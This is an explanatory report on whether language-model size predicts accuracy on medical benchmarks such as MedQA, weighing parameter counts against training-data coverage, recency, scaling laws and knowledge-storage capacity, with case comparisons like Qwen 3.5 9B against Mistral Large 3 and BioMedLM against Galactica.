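# Does model size predict accuracy on domain benchmarks when training data differ in coverage and recency?

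## The question and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually describe its size by its parameter count, the number of adjustable numerical weights inside it, in billions (B). Larger models have generally scored higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so people often use parameter count as a shorthand for ability. It is less reliable for specialised tests, because the answers depend on subject matter that one model's training text may cover well and another's may barely cover.

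Larger models do not always score higher on domain benchmarks. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal's *From Small to Large* reported results for fourteen models on the same four medical tests. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B, which has 9 billion parameters, answered 91.9% correctly. Mistral AI's Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion, answered 88.8% correctly, or about 40 fewer of the 1,273 questions. A case like this, in which the smaller of two models scores higher, is a size inversion.

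Chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95% confidence intervals overlap by only a tenth of a point, and if one treats the two scores as independent samples the gap comes to about 2.7 standard errors. But the inversion does not hold on all four tests:

| Test | Questions | Qwen 3.5 9B (%) | Mistral Large 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 91.9 | 88.8 |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 74.1 | 80.8 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 80.8 | 77.4 |
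| MedBullets | 303 | 77.2 | 82.2 |
| All four pooled | 3,076 | 82.9 | 83.7 |

Mistral AI also makes a small model, Ministral 8B, which scored 77.4% on MedQA. Its score differed from Qwen 3.5 9B's by 14.5 points, although the two models are about the same size. Someone relying only on parameter counts would have missed this gap and would also have wrongly expected Mistral Large 3 to beat Qwen 3.5 9B. Something other than size separates the two small models, and the obvious candidates are the content and age of their training text and the way their developers trained them.

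### Parameters, tokens and training

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, through the model. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights so that the token that actually followed becomes more probable. The weights come to encode facts as a by-product, because encoding the link between syphilis and penicillin helps the model predict the word after "the usual treatment for syphilis is". NVIDIA's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, a data sheet for a model from Meta, lists a pretraining corpus of more than 15 trillion tokens and a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, the date after which the corpus includes little or no text.

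Developers can train a finished model further through continued pretraining or fine-tuning. Continued pretraining applies the same next-token procedure to more running text, usually from one field. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) compares BioBERT, which was trained this way, with PubMedBERT, which was trained only on text from PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature. BioBERT started from the weights of BERT, a general model trained on Wikipedia and books, and continued on PubMed papers and abstracts. Fine-tuning uses examples of the task itself. Bolton, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing The Potential Of Mid-Sized Language Models For Clinical QA*, fine-tuned every parameter of four models on 10,178 MedQA training questions to make them respond with the letter of the correct option. The two methods overlap somewhat, since those questions and answers also contain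 some medical knowledge.

Some models have two parameter counts. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every weight is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Its total parameters are all those stored, while its active parameters are those used for any one token. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* (2025) lists 675B total and 41B active parameters for Mistral Large 3. Qwen 3.5 9B is dense, so Mistral Large 3 is 75 times as large by total parameters and between four and five times as large by active parameters.

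Whether a result is an inversion can depend on whether size is measured by total or active parameters. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B has 117B total parameters, uses 5.1B per token, and scored 90.6% on the same MedQA test, just below Qwen 3.5 9B. GPT-OSS 120B is thirteen times the size of the Qwen model by total parameters but smaller by active parameters, so the result is an inversion only by the first measure.

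The expectation that size matters comes from experiments in which researchers trained series of increasingly large models. The error in predicting the next token fell along a smooth curve, with each doubling in size bringing a smaller gain. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a curve, and it predicts a model's error from its size, its amount of training data or the computation used to train it. These experiments usually vary the size but not the kind of text, and the formula predicts error on running text, which is different from a score on a medical exam.

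### MedQA and the tests used beside it

In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) built MedQA from real and mock medical board exams for the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, all freely available online. They split the 12,723 English questions at random into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. They also removed one wrong option from each question, leaving four, so random guessing scores about 25%. In a typical question, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination, and his urine contains white blood cells but the culture grows nothing. The options are the organisms that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis, plus the autoimmune disease lupus. Choosing chlamydia requires textbook knowledge and a step or two of inference from the findings. The best system they tested answered 36.7% of the English test questions correctly.

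The real examination has three parts, called Steps. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the MedQA test set has 679 questions from Step 1, which relies more on textbook knowledge, and 594 from Steps 2 and 3, which rely more on applying that knowledge to patients. In the same paper, GPT-4 scored 78.6% on the version of MedQA with four answer options and 74.2% on the version that keeps all five, so a ranking should not mix scores from the two versions.

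Reports on MedQA often quote a pass mark of 60%, a figure that comes from the USMLE. According to its *Examination Results and Scoring*, candidates typically need about 60% of items correct to pass, and the exact share varies by Step and form. MedQA mixes Steps and includes mock questions, so 60% is only a rough standard for it. A bigger concern is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in training data, because questions that were free online in 2020 can easily end up in a pretraining corpus.

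Three other tests often appear next to MedQA:

- MedMCQA has about 193,000 questions from Indian postgraduate medical entrance examinations, in 21 subjects. They average about 13 tokens, against 117 for MedQA's English questions, and many ask for a single fact.
- PubMedQA, from Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, supplies the abstract of a study without its conclusion and asks for a yes, no or maybe to the study's research question. Much of the evidence is on the page, so memory should count for less.
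- MedBullets consists of 308 Step 2 and 3 style cases that a study website posted between April 2022 and December 2023. None of them appears in MedQA. (Nananukul and Kejriwal scored 303.)

### Coverage, recency and what "newer" means

Domain coverage is how much of a field's subject matter the training text contains and how often each fact recurs in it. Jin, Pan and colleagues collected 18 textbooks that American medical students use and had two physicians check 100 sampled exam questions against them. The books held enough evidence to answer 88. Together they contain 12.7 million tokens, less than a millionth of Llama 3.3's training corpus. Almost any large web corpus could therefore have room for the text a candidate needs, but this doesn't show whether a particular corpus includes that text or how often it repeats it.

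Coverage is also different from the share of a corpus that comes from one kind of source. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that academic text, which includes research papers, textbooks and mathematics, made up 28% of the training data for GPT-J, an early open model, and 2.5% of the data for Meta's first LLaMA. A smaller share can still amount to more text if the corpus is large enough. For example, 2.5% of ten trillion tokens is 250 billion tokens, while 28% of half a trillion is 140 billion. The academic category is also much broader than medicine.

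Recency is how close in time the training text is to the material in the test. The text can be too old or too new. Most models in use in 2026 have cutoffs years after MedQA's questions went online, so an even later cutoff cannot help by adding new medical knowledge. It might help by adding more copies and discussions of the same questions, which would be contamination.

People often put a small model's win down to its being newer. That word covers at least three different things.

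The corpus may contain more recent writing. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured how recent a model's training text is, separately from the cutoff its developer reports. It tested each model on monthly versions of some 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and defined the model's effective cutoff as the month whose wording it predicted best. RedPajama, an open model, had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, yet it predicted the 2019 versions best. Recent web crawls still contain a lot of old text, including old copies of the same articles.

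A training cutoff is only the end date of the training data. As RedPajama shows, a later cutoff can leave most of the data largely unchanged. The cutoff a developer declares can also differ, sometimes by many months, from the one indicated by testing the model.

A newer model can be trained with a better method without having more recent training data. Meta released Llama 3.1 70B in July 2024 and Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, both with a declared cutoff of December 2023. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and located the event dates at which accuracy dropped. For both Llama models, accuracy dropped at February 2023 and again at September 2023, so a later cutoff would not explain a better exam score for Llama 3.3.

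More often, several things change at once. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the Qwen team attributed Qwen 3.5's improvement over Qwen 3 to more training data and heavier reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards the model's successful attempts at problems. Comparing those two generations therefore can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the training method. The same problem affects the opening pair, which were released about three months apart. NVIDIA describes Mistral Large 3 as not being a dedicated reasoning model, and dedicated reasoning models can outperform it on strict reasoning.

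### What "size predicts accuracy" can mean

The weakest version of the claim is that the larger model is more accurate within a single family, meaning models of different sizes from one developer and generation, trained on similar data by a similar method. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced Ministral 8B and Mistral Large 3 together, and the larger model scored 11.4 points higher on MedQA. The definition requires one generation because models from the same developer can differ in more than size. Llama 3.1 8B dates from July 2024 and Llama 4 Maverick, with 400B total parameters, from April 2025, so a comparison between them mixes the effect of size with nine months of other changes.

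A stronger claim is that size predicts how models rank across families, so a buyer could roughly place any model from its parameter count. Qwen 3.5 9B is a counterexample to a strict form of this claim, but larger models may still tend to be more accurate. Researchers usually measure this tendency with R², the share of the variation in accuracy across a group of models that a formula based on size accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). R² depends heavily on which models are included. A sample running from 1B to 1,000B parameters will generally give a higher R² than one running from 7B to 70B, even if size has the same effect in both. Even when R² is high, there can be many pairs of mid-sized models in which the smaller one is more accurate.

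One of the two claims could be true without the other. Accuracy could rise with size within every family while differences between families outweigh that effect. Parameter count would then be a good guide for choosing among Mistral's models but not for choosing among all developers' models.

The most demanding claim is that size still helps predict accuracy once the data are known. In medicine, for example, parameter count would have to improve a prediction that already accounted for how much medical text each model was trained on, how often the relevant facts recurred in it and how old it was. A cross-family R² cannot test this claim, because developers who can afford larger models can usually afford more text as well, so some of the accuracy attributed to size is due to the data. Separating the two effects requires comparing models that differ only in size or only in training data. Longpre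 and colleagues varied the data, training 28 models of 1.5B parameters on corpora that differed in age, filtering or mix of sources.

### What developers do not disclose

For most leading models, nobody outside the company can run that test, partly because the models' sizes are unpublished. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus tied for the top MedQA score, and neither has a published parameter count. Nananukul and Kejriwal classed each as the "larger" model of a pair based on how its provider markets it. That may well be right, but it doesn't provide a parameter count to compare with accuracy.

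Information on training corpora is harder to find, even for models whose weights anyone can download. Qwen's page for the 9B base model details the architecture, down to the number of attention heads, but gives no corpus, token count or cutoff date. NVIDIA's entry for Mistral Large 3 has "Undisclosed" in every field on training data. Meta describes the text behind Llama 3.3 as "a new mix of publicly available online data". European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* classes that data as nowhere disclosed or documented. So the pair that opened this discussion can be compared on published size, but not on the coverage or recency of their training data.

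An older result is hard to interpret because the training data are undisclosed. Bolton and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral 7B in the same way on the same MedQA questions, with a comparable search for good training settings. The models are the same size, but one reached 47.3% and the other 59.1%. Differences in pretraining data would be a natural explanation, but both corpora are listed as "Unknown", and a difference in architecture or training method would fit the scores just as well.

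Researchers can only partly work around this. They can probe a closed model, as Pęzik and colleagues did with news questions, which shows how recent its knowledge is but not how much medical text it was trained on. They can study the minority of models with open corpora. Or they can train their own models and control everything, but only at sizes they can afford, such as 1.5B parameters, which is 1/450 the size of Mistral Large 3.

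## What theory says about size, data coverage and stored knowledge

The best-known scaling law predicts a model's error from its parameter count and the number of tokens it trained on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

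L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. The error for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, so a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the penalty for limited parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training data. The first shrinks towards zero as N grows and the second as D grows, so adding parameters doesn't reduce the data penalty.

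The constants have a history. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper, refitted the formula and got different values:

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

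A lead author of the 2022 paper confirmed that the original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over training runs instead of summing them. The original constants imply that training on about 70 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a computing budget. The corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with the two other estimation methods in the same paper. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, a 2026 paper, criticizes one of those methods for systematic biases. The constants are good enough for rough comparisons, but the standard error on B alone is more than half its value.

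### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by building Chinchilla, a 70B model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. They compared it with Gopher, a 280B model trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same amount of computation. The corrected constants give:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280B | 70B |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
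| Size penalty, A/N^α | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty, B/D^β | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower its loss by 0.031, but its shorter training raises it by 0.057. Chinchilla, the smaller model, should therefore have the lower loss. The original constants give the same ranking (1.921 for Chinchilla and 1.967 for Gopher). To match Chinchilla with only 300 billion training tokens, a model would need roughly 2 trillion parameters.

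A gap of 0.026 in loss means that Chinchilla gives the correct next token a probability about 2.6% higher, in relative terms, than Gopher does. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, and Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects. Small differences in loss can therefore accompany large differences in exam scores, and the formula has no term for converting loss into scores.

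This size inversion has unusually few other explanations, because the two models trained on the same dataset, though in slightly different proportions and with some other differences, such as the optimiser. It shows that a model trained on nearly five times as much data can outperform one four times its size.

The amount of training data probably doesn't explain why Qwen 3.5 9B beat Mistral Large 3 on MedQA either. With unlimited data, the formula gives a 9B model a loss of about 1.98. A dense 675B model would reach that loss after about 320 billion tokens, and a model with only Mistral Large 3's 41B active parameters would reach it after about 1.8 trillion. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* that developers now train even models below 7B on 4 to 30 trillion tokens. Mistral AI has not disclosed its token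 count, but it would be surprising if its largest model had received less. This calculation extrapolates a long way from constants from 2022 and applies them to a mixture-of-experts model, which they were not fitted to. Still, factors that the formula leaves out are more likely explanations.

The formula's main omission is the kind of text. D counts only tokens, so it is the same for a trillion tokens of medical journals as for a trillion tokens of football commentary. Hoffmann and colleagues' main runs all used the same mixture of 45% web pages, 30% books, 10% from a second web collection called C4, 10% news, 4% code and 1% Wikipedia. They repeated part of the analysis on C4 alone and on code alone, and again found that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly equal rates. This supports their advice on how to divide a computing budget, but it doesn't show how training on one kind of text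 affects error on another.

### Adding the mixture to the formula

Later work puts the composition of the data into the law. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, proposed this version for a corpus drawn from k domains:

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is now the loss on a target domain, such as medical text, which need not be one of the k domains in the corpus. Each h is one domain's share of the training tokens, and the shares add up to 1. Each C measures how useful that domain is for the target, and each γ sets how quickly the benefit changes as the share grows. A more useful mixture makes the sum larger and its reciprocal smaller. The last two terms are the usual penalties for limited model size and data.

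The new term contains neither N nor D, so neither a larger model nor more data from the same mixture can remove the error that a poor mixture adds. A size inversion, where the smaller model wins on the target domain, therefore occurs if the smaller model's better mixture lowers the loss by more than its smaller size raises it. For example, with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, going from 70B down to 7B adds 0.10 to the loss, so the 7B model needs a mixture term at least 0.10 lower. Going from 700B down to 70B adds only about 0.045. If the law holds at those sizes, a better mixture should offset a tenfold size gap more easily between two very large models than between two small ones.

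Shukor and colleagues also tried a "joint" law, in which A and B depend on the mixture as well, so extra parameters can help more on some corpora than on others. They fitted both laws to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters trained on seven kinds of text, then predicted the loss of 3B and 7B models. For the simpler law, the average error ranged from 0.31% on C4 to 4.45% on Wikipedia, which is probably the closest of the seven to what an exam tests. An error of 4.45% on a loss near 2 is about 0.09, almost as large as the effect of the tenfold cut in size just described.

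They then trained four 7B models on 150 billion tokens each, changing only the mixture. The models scored 25%, 30%, 32% and 37% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The highest score came from the mixture they had used the law to choose, which was meant to minimise loss on a small, high-quality dataset of instructions. Twelve points is a big spread for models of identical size and training length, although all four scores are low and each comes from a single run.

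The mixture may also change β, the exponent that sets how fast a model improves with more data. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, fitted such a law to 52 open models of 70 million to 20 billion parameters, using their documented training mixtures. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, β was 0.45 for models trained on a full mixture and 0.18 for models trained on the same mixture without code. Ten times as much data cuts the data penalty to about a third when β is 0.45, but only to about two thirds when it is 0.18. A token count is therefore a poor guide unless one also knows the mixture. Size and token count together gave an R² of 0.41 on HumanEval, and adding the mixture raised it to 0.92.

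Shukor and colleagues had let the exponents vary too and found no significant improvement. The two results may be compatible, because Shukor and colleagues kept a minimum share of every domain in their mixtures, such as 10%, while Hamidieh and colleagues included corpora with all code removed. A model may lose far more when a subject goes from scarce to absent. Shukor and colleagues also predicted loss on running text, whereas Hamidieh and colleagues mostly predicted benchmark results. Hamidieh and colleagues' estimates are largely observational, but they used their law to pick the best and worst mixtures, trained new models on them, and found that the models ranked as predicted. Neither group used a medical test, so a changing exponent for medicine is a reasonable guess by analogy with code.

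### Scarce domain text still favours larger models

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) found that when specialised text is scarce, as it often is, larger models make better use of it than smaller ones. More than 2,000 training runs mixed a small amount of target text, such as German or mathematics, with abundant general text, and repeated the target text as often as the mixture required. A large model can memorise a small dataset instead of learning from it, and the larger models did begin to overfit sooner, meaning that their error on unseen target text began to rise. But by then they had already reached a lower error than the smaller models ever did.

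Mixing scarce text with general text made repeating it much safer. A common rule is to repeat a dataset no more than about four times when it is the only source, but scarce text in a mixture could be repeated 15 to 20 times. Twenty passes through Jin and colleagues' 18 medical textbooks would take 254 million tokens, less than 0.002% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, so a developer could cover the textbook syllabus while adding very little to the training data.

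Broader data also helped. When Sedova and colleagues filtered web text for quality, repeating only the top 1% gave a loss of 2.80 after 30 billion tokens, compared with 2.33 for a larger set drawn from roughly the top 10%. All their models had between 101 million and 805 million parameters, so applying these results to a 9B model and a 675B one is an extrapolation. With that caveat, they suggest that better domain data helps a small model outperform a large one only if the large one did not get the same data.

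### Would an exam syllabus fill a small model?

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, but an exam question may depend on a single fact, so the number of facts a model's weights can hold also matters. Researchers measure this capacity in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and three bits are enough to name one of eight equally likely cities.

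Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of imaginary people, choosing birth dates, universities and employers at random so that they knew exactly how much information the text contained. When each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, a model could store about 2 bits per parameter in a form it could use to answer questions. At 100 exposures, this fell to about 1 bit. Mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than dense models of the same total size, although they used only 8.8% of their parameters for any one token. Total parameters therefore look like a better measure of size for stored knowledge than parameters used per token.

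Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured memorisation by how much the model helped compress each string. This is a looser test than answering a question about a fact. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure from a different set-up, about 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of undisclosed models from their factual knowledge, takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the usual range.

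Consider a model with 2.7 billion parameters. At 2 bits each it could hold 5.4 billion bits, and at 3.6 bits each about 9.7 billion. How much of that would a medical syllabus need? The following is only an illustration, with the 18 textbooks standing in for the syllabus:

- Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That is at most 0.7 bits per word. At the same rate, the 12.7 million tokens in the 18 books would contain about 9 million bits, or 0.2% of the lower capacity figure.
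- A much more demanding assumption is that the model stores the books word for word without any compression. At 16 bits per token, enough to pick one item from a vocabulary of 65,536, this takes about 203 million bits, or just under 4%.

Even at 0.78 bits per parameter, the second figure would be only about 10% of capacity. A syllabus a few times longer than these textbooks would still fit, so lack of space is a poor explanation for a small model failing a medical exam.

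But medical knowledge shares this capacity with everything else in the training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8B model whose training text took up around 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about 0.05% as much. The model can't store nearly all of that text, and what it does store depends partly on repetition. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven eighths of the training tokens were "junk" and each useful fact appeared 100 times. The model stored 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. At 1,000 exposures, the reduction was only 1.3-fold. Marking the source at the start of the useful text cut the 20-fold loss to twofold.

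With the 20-fold reduction, the 2.7B model could store about 135 million bits of useful knowledge. That is still more than enough for the 9 million bits of the first estimate, but not for the word-for-word version. In a general web crawl, the volume of other text is far more than seven times that of medical text, although much of it is useful for something.

Specialisation can free up a model's capacity. Seto and colleagues trained models with 12.9 million parameters on two artificial phone books of 80,000 entries each. When the books had no entries in common, a single model trained on both throughout recalled almost nothing accurately. Two copies did much better when each spent enough of its training on just one book. The phone numbers in both books total about 12 million bits, or 0.9 bits per parameter, so the single model failed well below the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li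 found possible. That figure is for long training on clean data, and models may store far less after ordinary training.

### Facts that seldom occur

Evidence from real corpora also suggests that repetition matters. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that named both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176B parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. Size mattered too, since on questions with more than 100,000 such documents the 176B model was over four times as accurate as a 560-million-parameter version.

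The count is crude, since in a hand-checked sample of 300 documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Kandpal and colleagues checked in two ways whether rare facts simply make for harder questions. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a 4.8B model twice, the second time after deleting the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell sharply where there had been many documents to delete. The second test is stronger because it changed coverage while holding model size fixed.

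For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of BLOOM's size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human performance (the paper's introduction gives 10^15 as an example). Neither number is a forecast, and training methods have changed a great deal since 2022. Adding parameters was an inefficient substitute for more mentions of a fact. Supplying a paragraph with the answer was far more efficient, and it removed the disadvantage of rare facts altogether.

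In the same paper, the number of relevant documents per question had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 across five public corpora, so facts that are rare in one large corpus tend to be rare in the others. This counts against coverage as an explanation for differences between developers. But rank correlations ignore quantity. The facts could rank in the same order even if one corpus contained ten times as much medicine as another.

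The relation between size and frequency may also have thresholds. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes abrupt changes in what models learn when their size, or the share of knowledge-rich text in the mixture, crosses a critical value. It links the frequency needed for learning to model size by a power law.

### One formula for size and topic frequency

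In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) put the two factors into one equation. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. The topics ranged from broad to narrow. In the health group, the broadest was "health", with 8.5 million works in the research catalogue OpenAlex, and the narrowest was insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria, with 1,331.

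The automated service SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with published records. A language model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. The two scores were multiplied to give a quality score from 0 to 1. Human reviewers agreed with SourceVerify in 94.4% of 301 ratings, and it never classified a fabricated reference as real. Smith is a co-founder of SourceVerify, so the other four authors ran the human review independently.

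Their equation is based on the idea that recall means picking out a signal from noise. A model represents each concept as a direction in a space with fewer dimensions than there are concepts. The directions therefore overlap, and retrieving one concept also brings in a little of many others, which is the noise. In a space of n dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√n, so the noise falls as the model grows. The signal is how strongly the model has encoded the concept, and it rises with the number of times the concept appeared in training. The model recalls the concept when the signal exceeds the noise.

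If signal and noise are both power laws, their ratio is a power of frequency multiplied by a power of size, and the logarithm of the ratio is a simple sum. Smith and colleagues passed that sum through a sigmoid σ, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the parameter count in billions and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. For infectious disease, with 469,401 works, the equation gives an 8B model a quality of 0.22 and a 70B model 0.54. For bed nets, the values are 0.08 and 0.26, so the small model does almost as well on the broad topic as the large one does on the narrow topic. The curve is steepest in the middle, so extra size or coverage helps most when a model is close to recalling something and little when recall is very unlikely or already reliable. The signal-to-noise account is offered as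 a motivation for the curve, not a derivation of it.

The equation was fitted to the 16 dense models, which ranged from 1B to 405B parameters and came from four families, giving 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone accounted for 42% of the variance and topic frequency for another 18%, for a total R² of 0.60. The R² values within single families, between 0.74 and 0.94, are not directly comparable with that total because they come from straight-line fits of average quality against size, with one point per model and only three to six models in each family. The same kind of fit across all 16 models gives 0.79, which is inside the range for single families, so the higher values are weak evidence that size predicts much better once the developer is fixed.

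Even so, the differences between developers were large. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.322, while Qwen3 8B scored 0.054 with its reasoning mode off. That gap of 0.27 between two models of the same size is larger than the 0.224 gain from a tenfold increase in size within the Llama family. Llama 3.1 8B also beat Google's larger Gemma 3 27B, which scored 0.220. Smith and colleagues attribute these differences to training procedure or data curation, but they could not tell which because they had no access to the training corpora.

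Another of their results supports the role of frequency and does not depend on comparing topics. Among the real references that models recalled, the median number of citations was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405B base model. Larger models recalled less-cited papers, as expected if they learn a paper from fewer mentions.

### How much coverage makes up for a tenfold cut in size?

Smith and colleagues found that quality rose by about 0.224 for each tenfold increase in model size and by about 0.080 for each tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic. At those rates, offsetting a tenfold cut in size would take roughly 630 times as many works on the topic (10^(0.224/0.080) = 10^2.8). If this carried over directly to training data, a small model could rarely make up for its size with better coverage.

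The figure is rough. It takes the size slope from a fit to the Llama models alone and the topic slope from a fit to all four families. Using both coefficients from the joint equation (1.48 and 0.46) gives about 1,650-fold, and using a version of the equation for title correctness alone gives 10,000-fold. Small changes in either slope change the answer greatly because the ratio of the slopes is an exponent.

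The topic measure is a bigger problem because it counts works in OpenAlex, not how often a corpus mentions a fact. A field with more papers also has more facts to know, so a hundredfold increase in papers may raise the mentions of any one fact much less than a hundredfold. Nobody has measured that relation, but if mentions grew with the square root of the number of papers, for example, the 630-fold increase in papers would correspond to a 25-fold increase in mentions. The increase in targeted coverage needed to replace size could therefore be far smaller than 630-fold. A developer who adds medical text can also choose text that repeats the facts an exam tests.

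Recalling a reference unaided is also a much harder test of memory than choosing among four options. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored only 0.136 in Smith and colleagues' test, below Llama 3.1 8B, yet it answered 90.6% of MedQA questions correctly. Doing well on MedQA therefore doesn't depend mainly on the ability to recall obscure papers.

### What the theory predicts

These laws and experiments lead to several predictions that evidence from real benchmarks could support or contradict:

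- Within a family, larger models should score higher on domain tests, with smaller gains at each step up. Regular inversions between models trained on the same data would be hard to reconcile with any of the formulas above.
- Between families, inversions should be most common when the size gap is modest, or when the smaller model's corpus covers the domain much better. The largest gaps should be hard to overturn by token count alone.
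- Adding domain text to a fixed model should help most where its original corpus was thin. It should help less on a subject like general medicine, which the web already covers heavily, than on a narrow specialty.
- If a small and a large model receive the same domain text, the larger one should usually stay ahead.
- Size should matter more for questions about rare facts than for common ones, and less when the test supplies the evidence, as PubMedQA does.

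None of these equations has a separate term for recency. In them, newer text matters by changing coverage. A fact that first appeared after the training text ends has zero coverage, and no number of parameters makes up for that.

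## Head-to-head cases of smaller specialised models against larger general ones

In theory, a small model could beat a larger one if its training text covers the subject much better. Since late 2022, researchers have compared individual small models with much larger ones, mostly on medical questions. The specialised model has won some of these comparisons and lost others. In the best-known reversal, a general model beat a larger specialised one.

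### BioMedLM and Galactica

In November 2022 Meta AI released Galactica, a 120B model trained on scientific writing. A month later Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and MosaicML released BioMedLM, a 2.7B model trained only on biomedical papers. CRFM reported MedQA scores of 50.3% for BioMedLM and 44.4% for Galactica, which is 44 times as large.

CRFM fine-tuned BioMedLM on MedQA's training questions, while Galactica answered zero-shot, with no fine-tuning on those questions and no worked examples in its prompt. This difference could easily account for the 5.9-point gap. BioMedLM scored 50.3% when its developers added an output layer that rates each answer option, and 54.7% when they also trained it on MedMCQA questions. It scored 46.3% in a later study that trained it to write the letter of the correct option. Two other fine-tuned models, DRAGON and BioLinkBERT, also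 beat Galactica on MedQA, with only about 350 million parameters each.

Galactica is also a specialised model, but its field is broader than BioMedLM's. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a corpus of 106 billion tokens, with 83% from 48 million scientific papers and most of the rest from code and reference material. Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (2024), in *BioMedLM*, trained their model on 34.6 billion tokens of PubMed abstracts and articles for 8.67 passes, a total of 300 billion tokens. Scores on other tests fit this difference in breadth. BioMedLM led on MedMCQA (57.3% to 52.9%), again after fine-tuning, while Galactica led by 8 points on college biology and by 3 on PubMedQA.

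Google's Flan-PaLM, a general model of the same period with 540B parameters, scored 67.2% on MedQA with a few worked examples in its prompt, much higher than BioMedLM or Galactica. BioMedLM's win over Galactica therefore didn't show that a small medical model could match the largest general ones.

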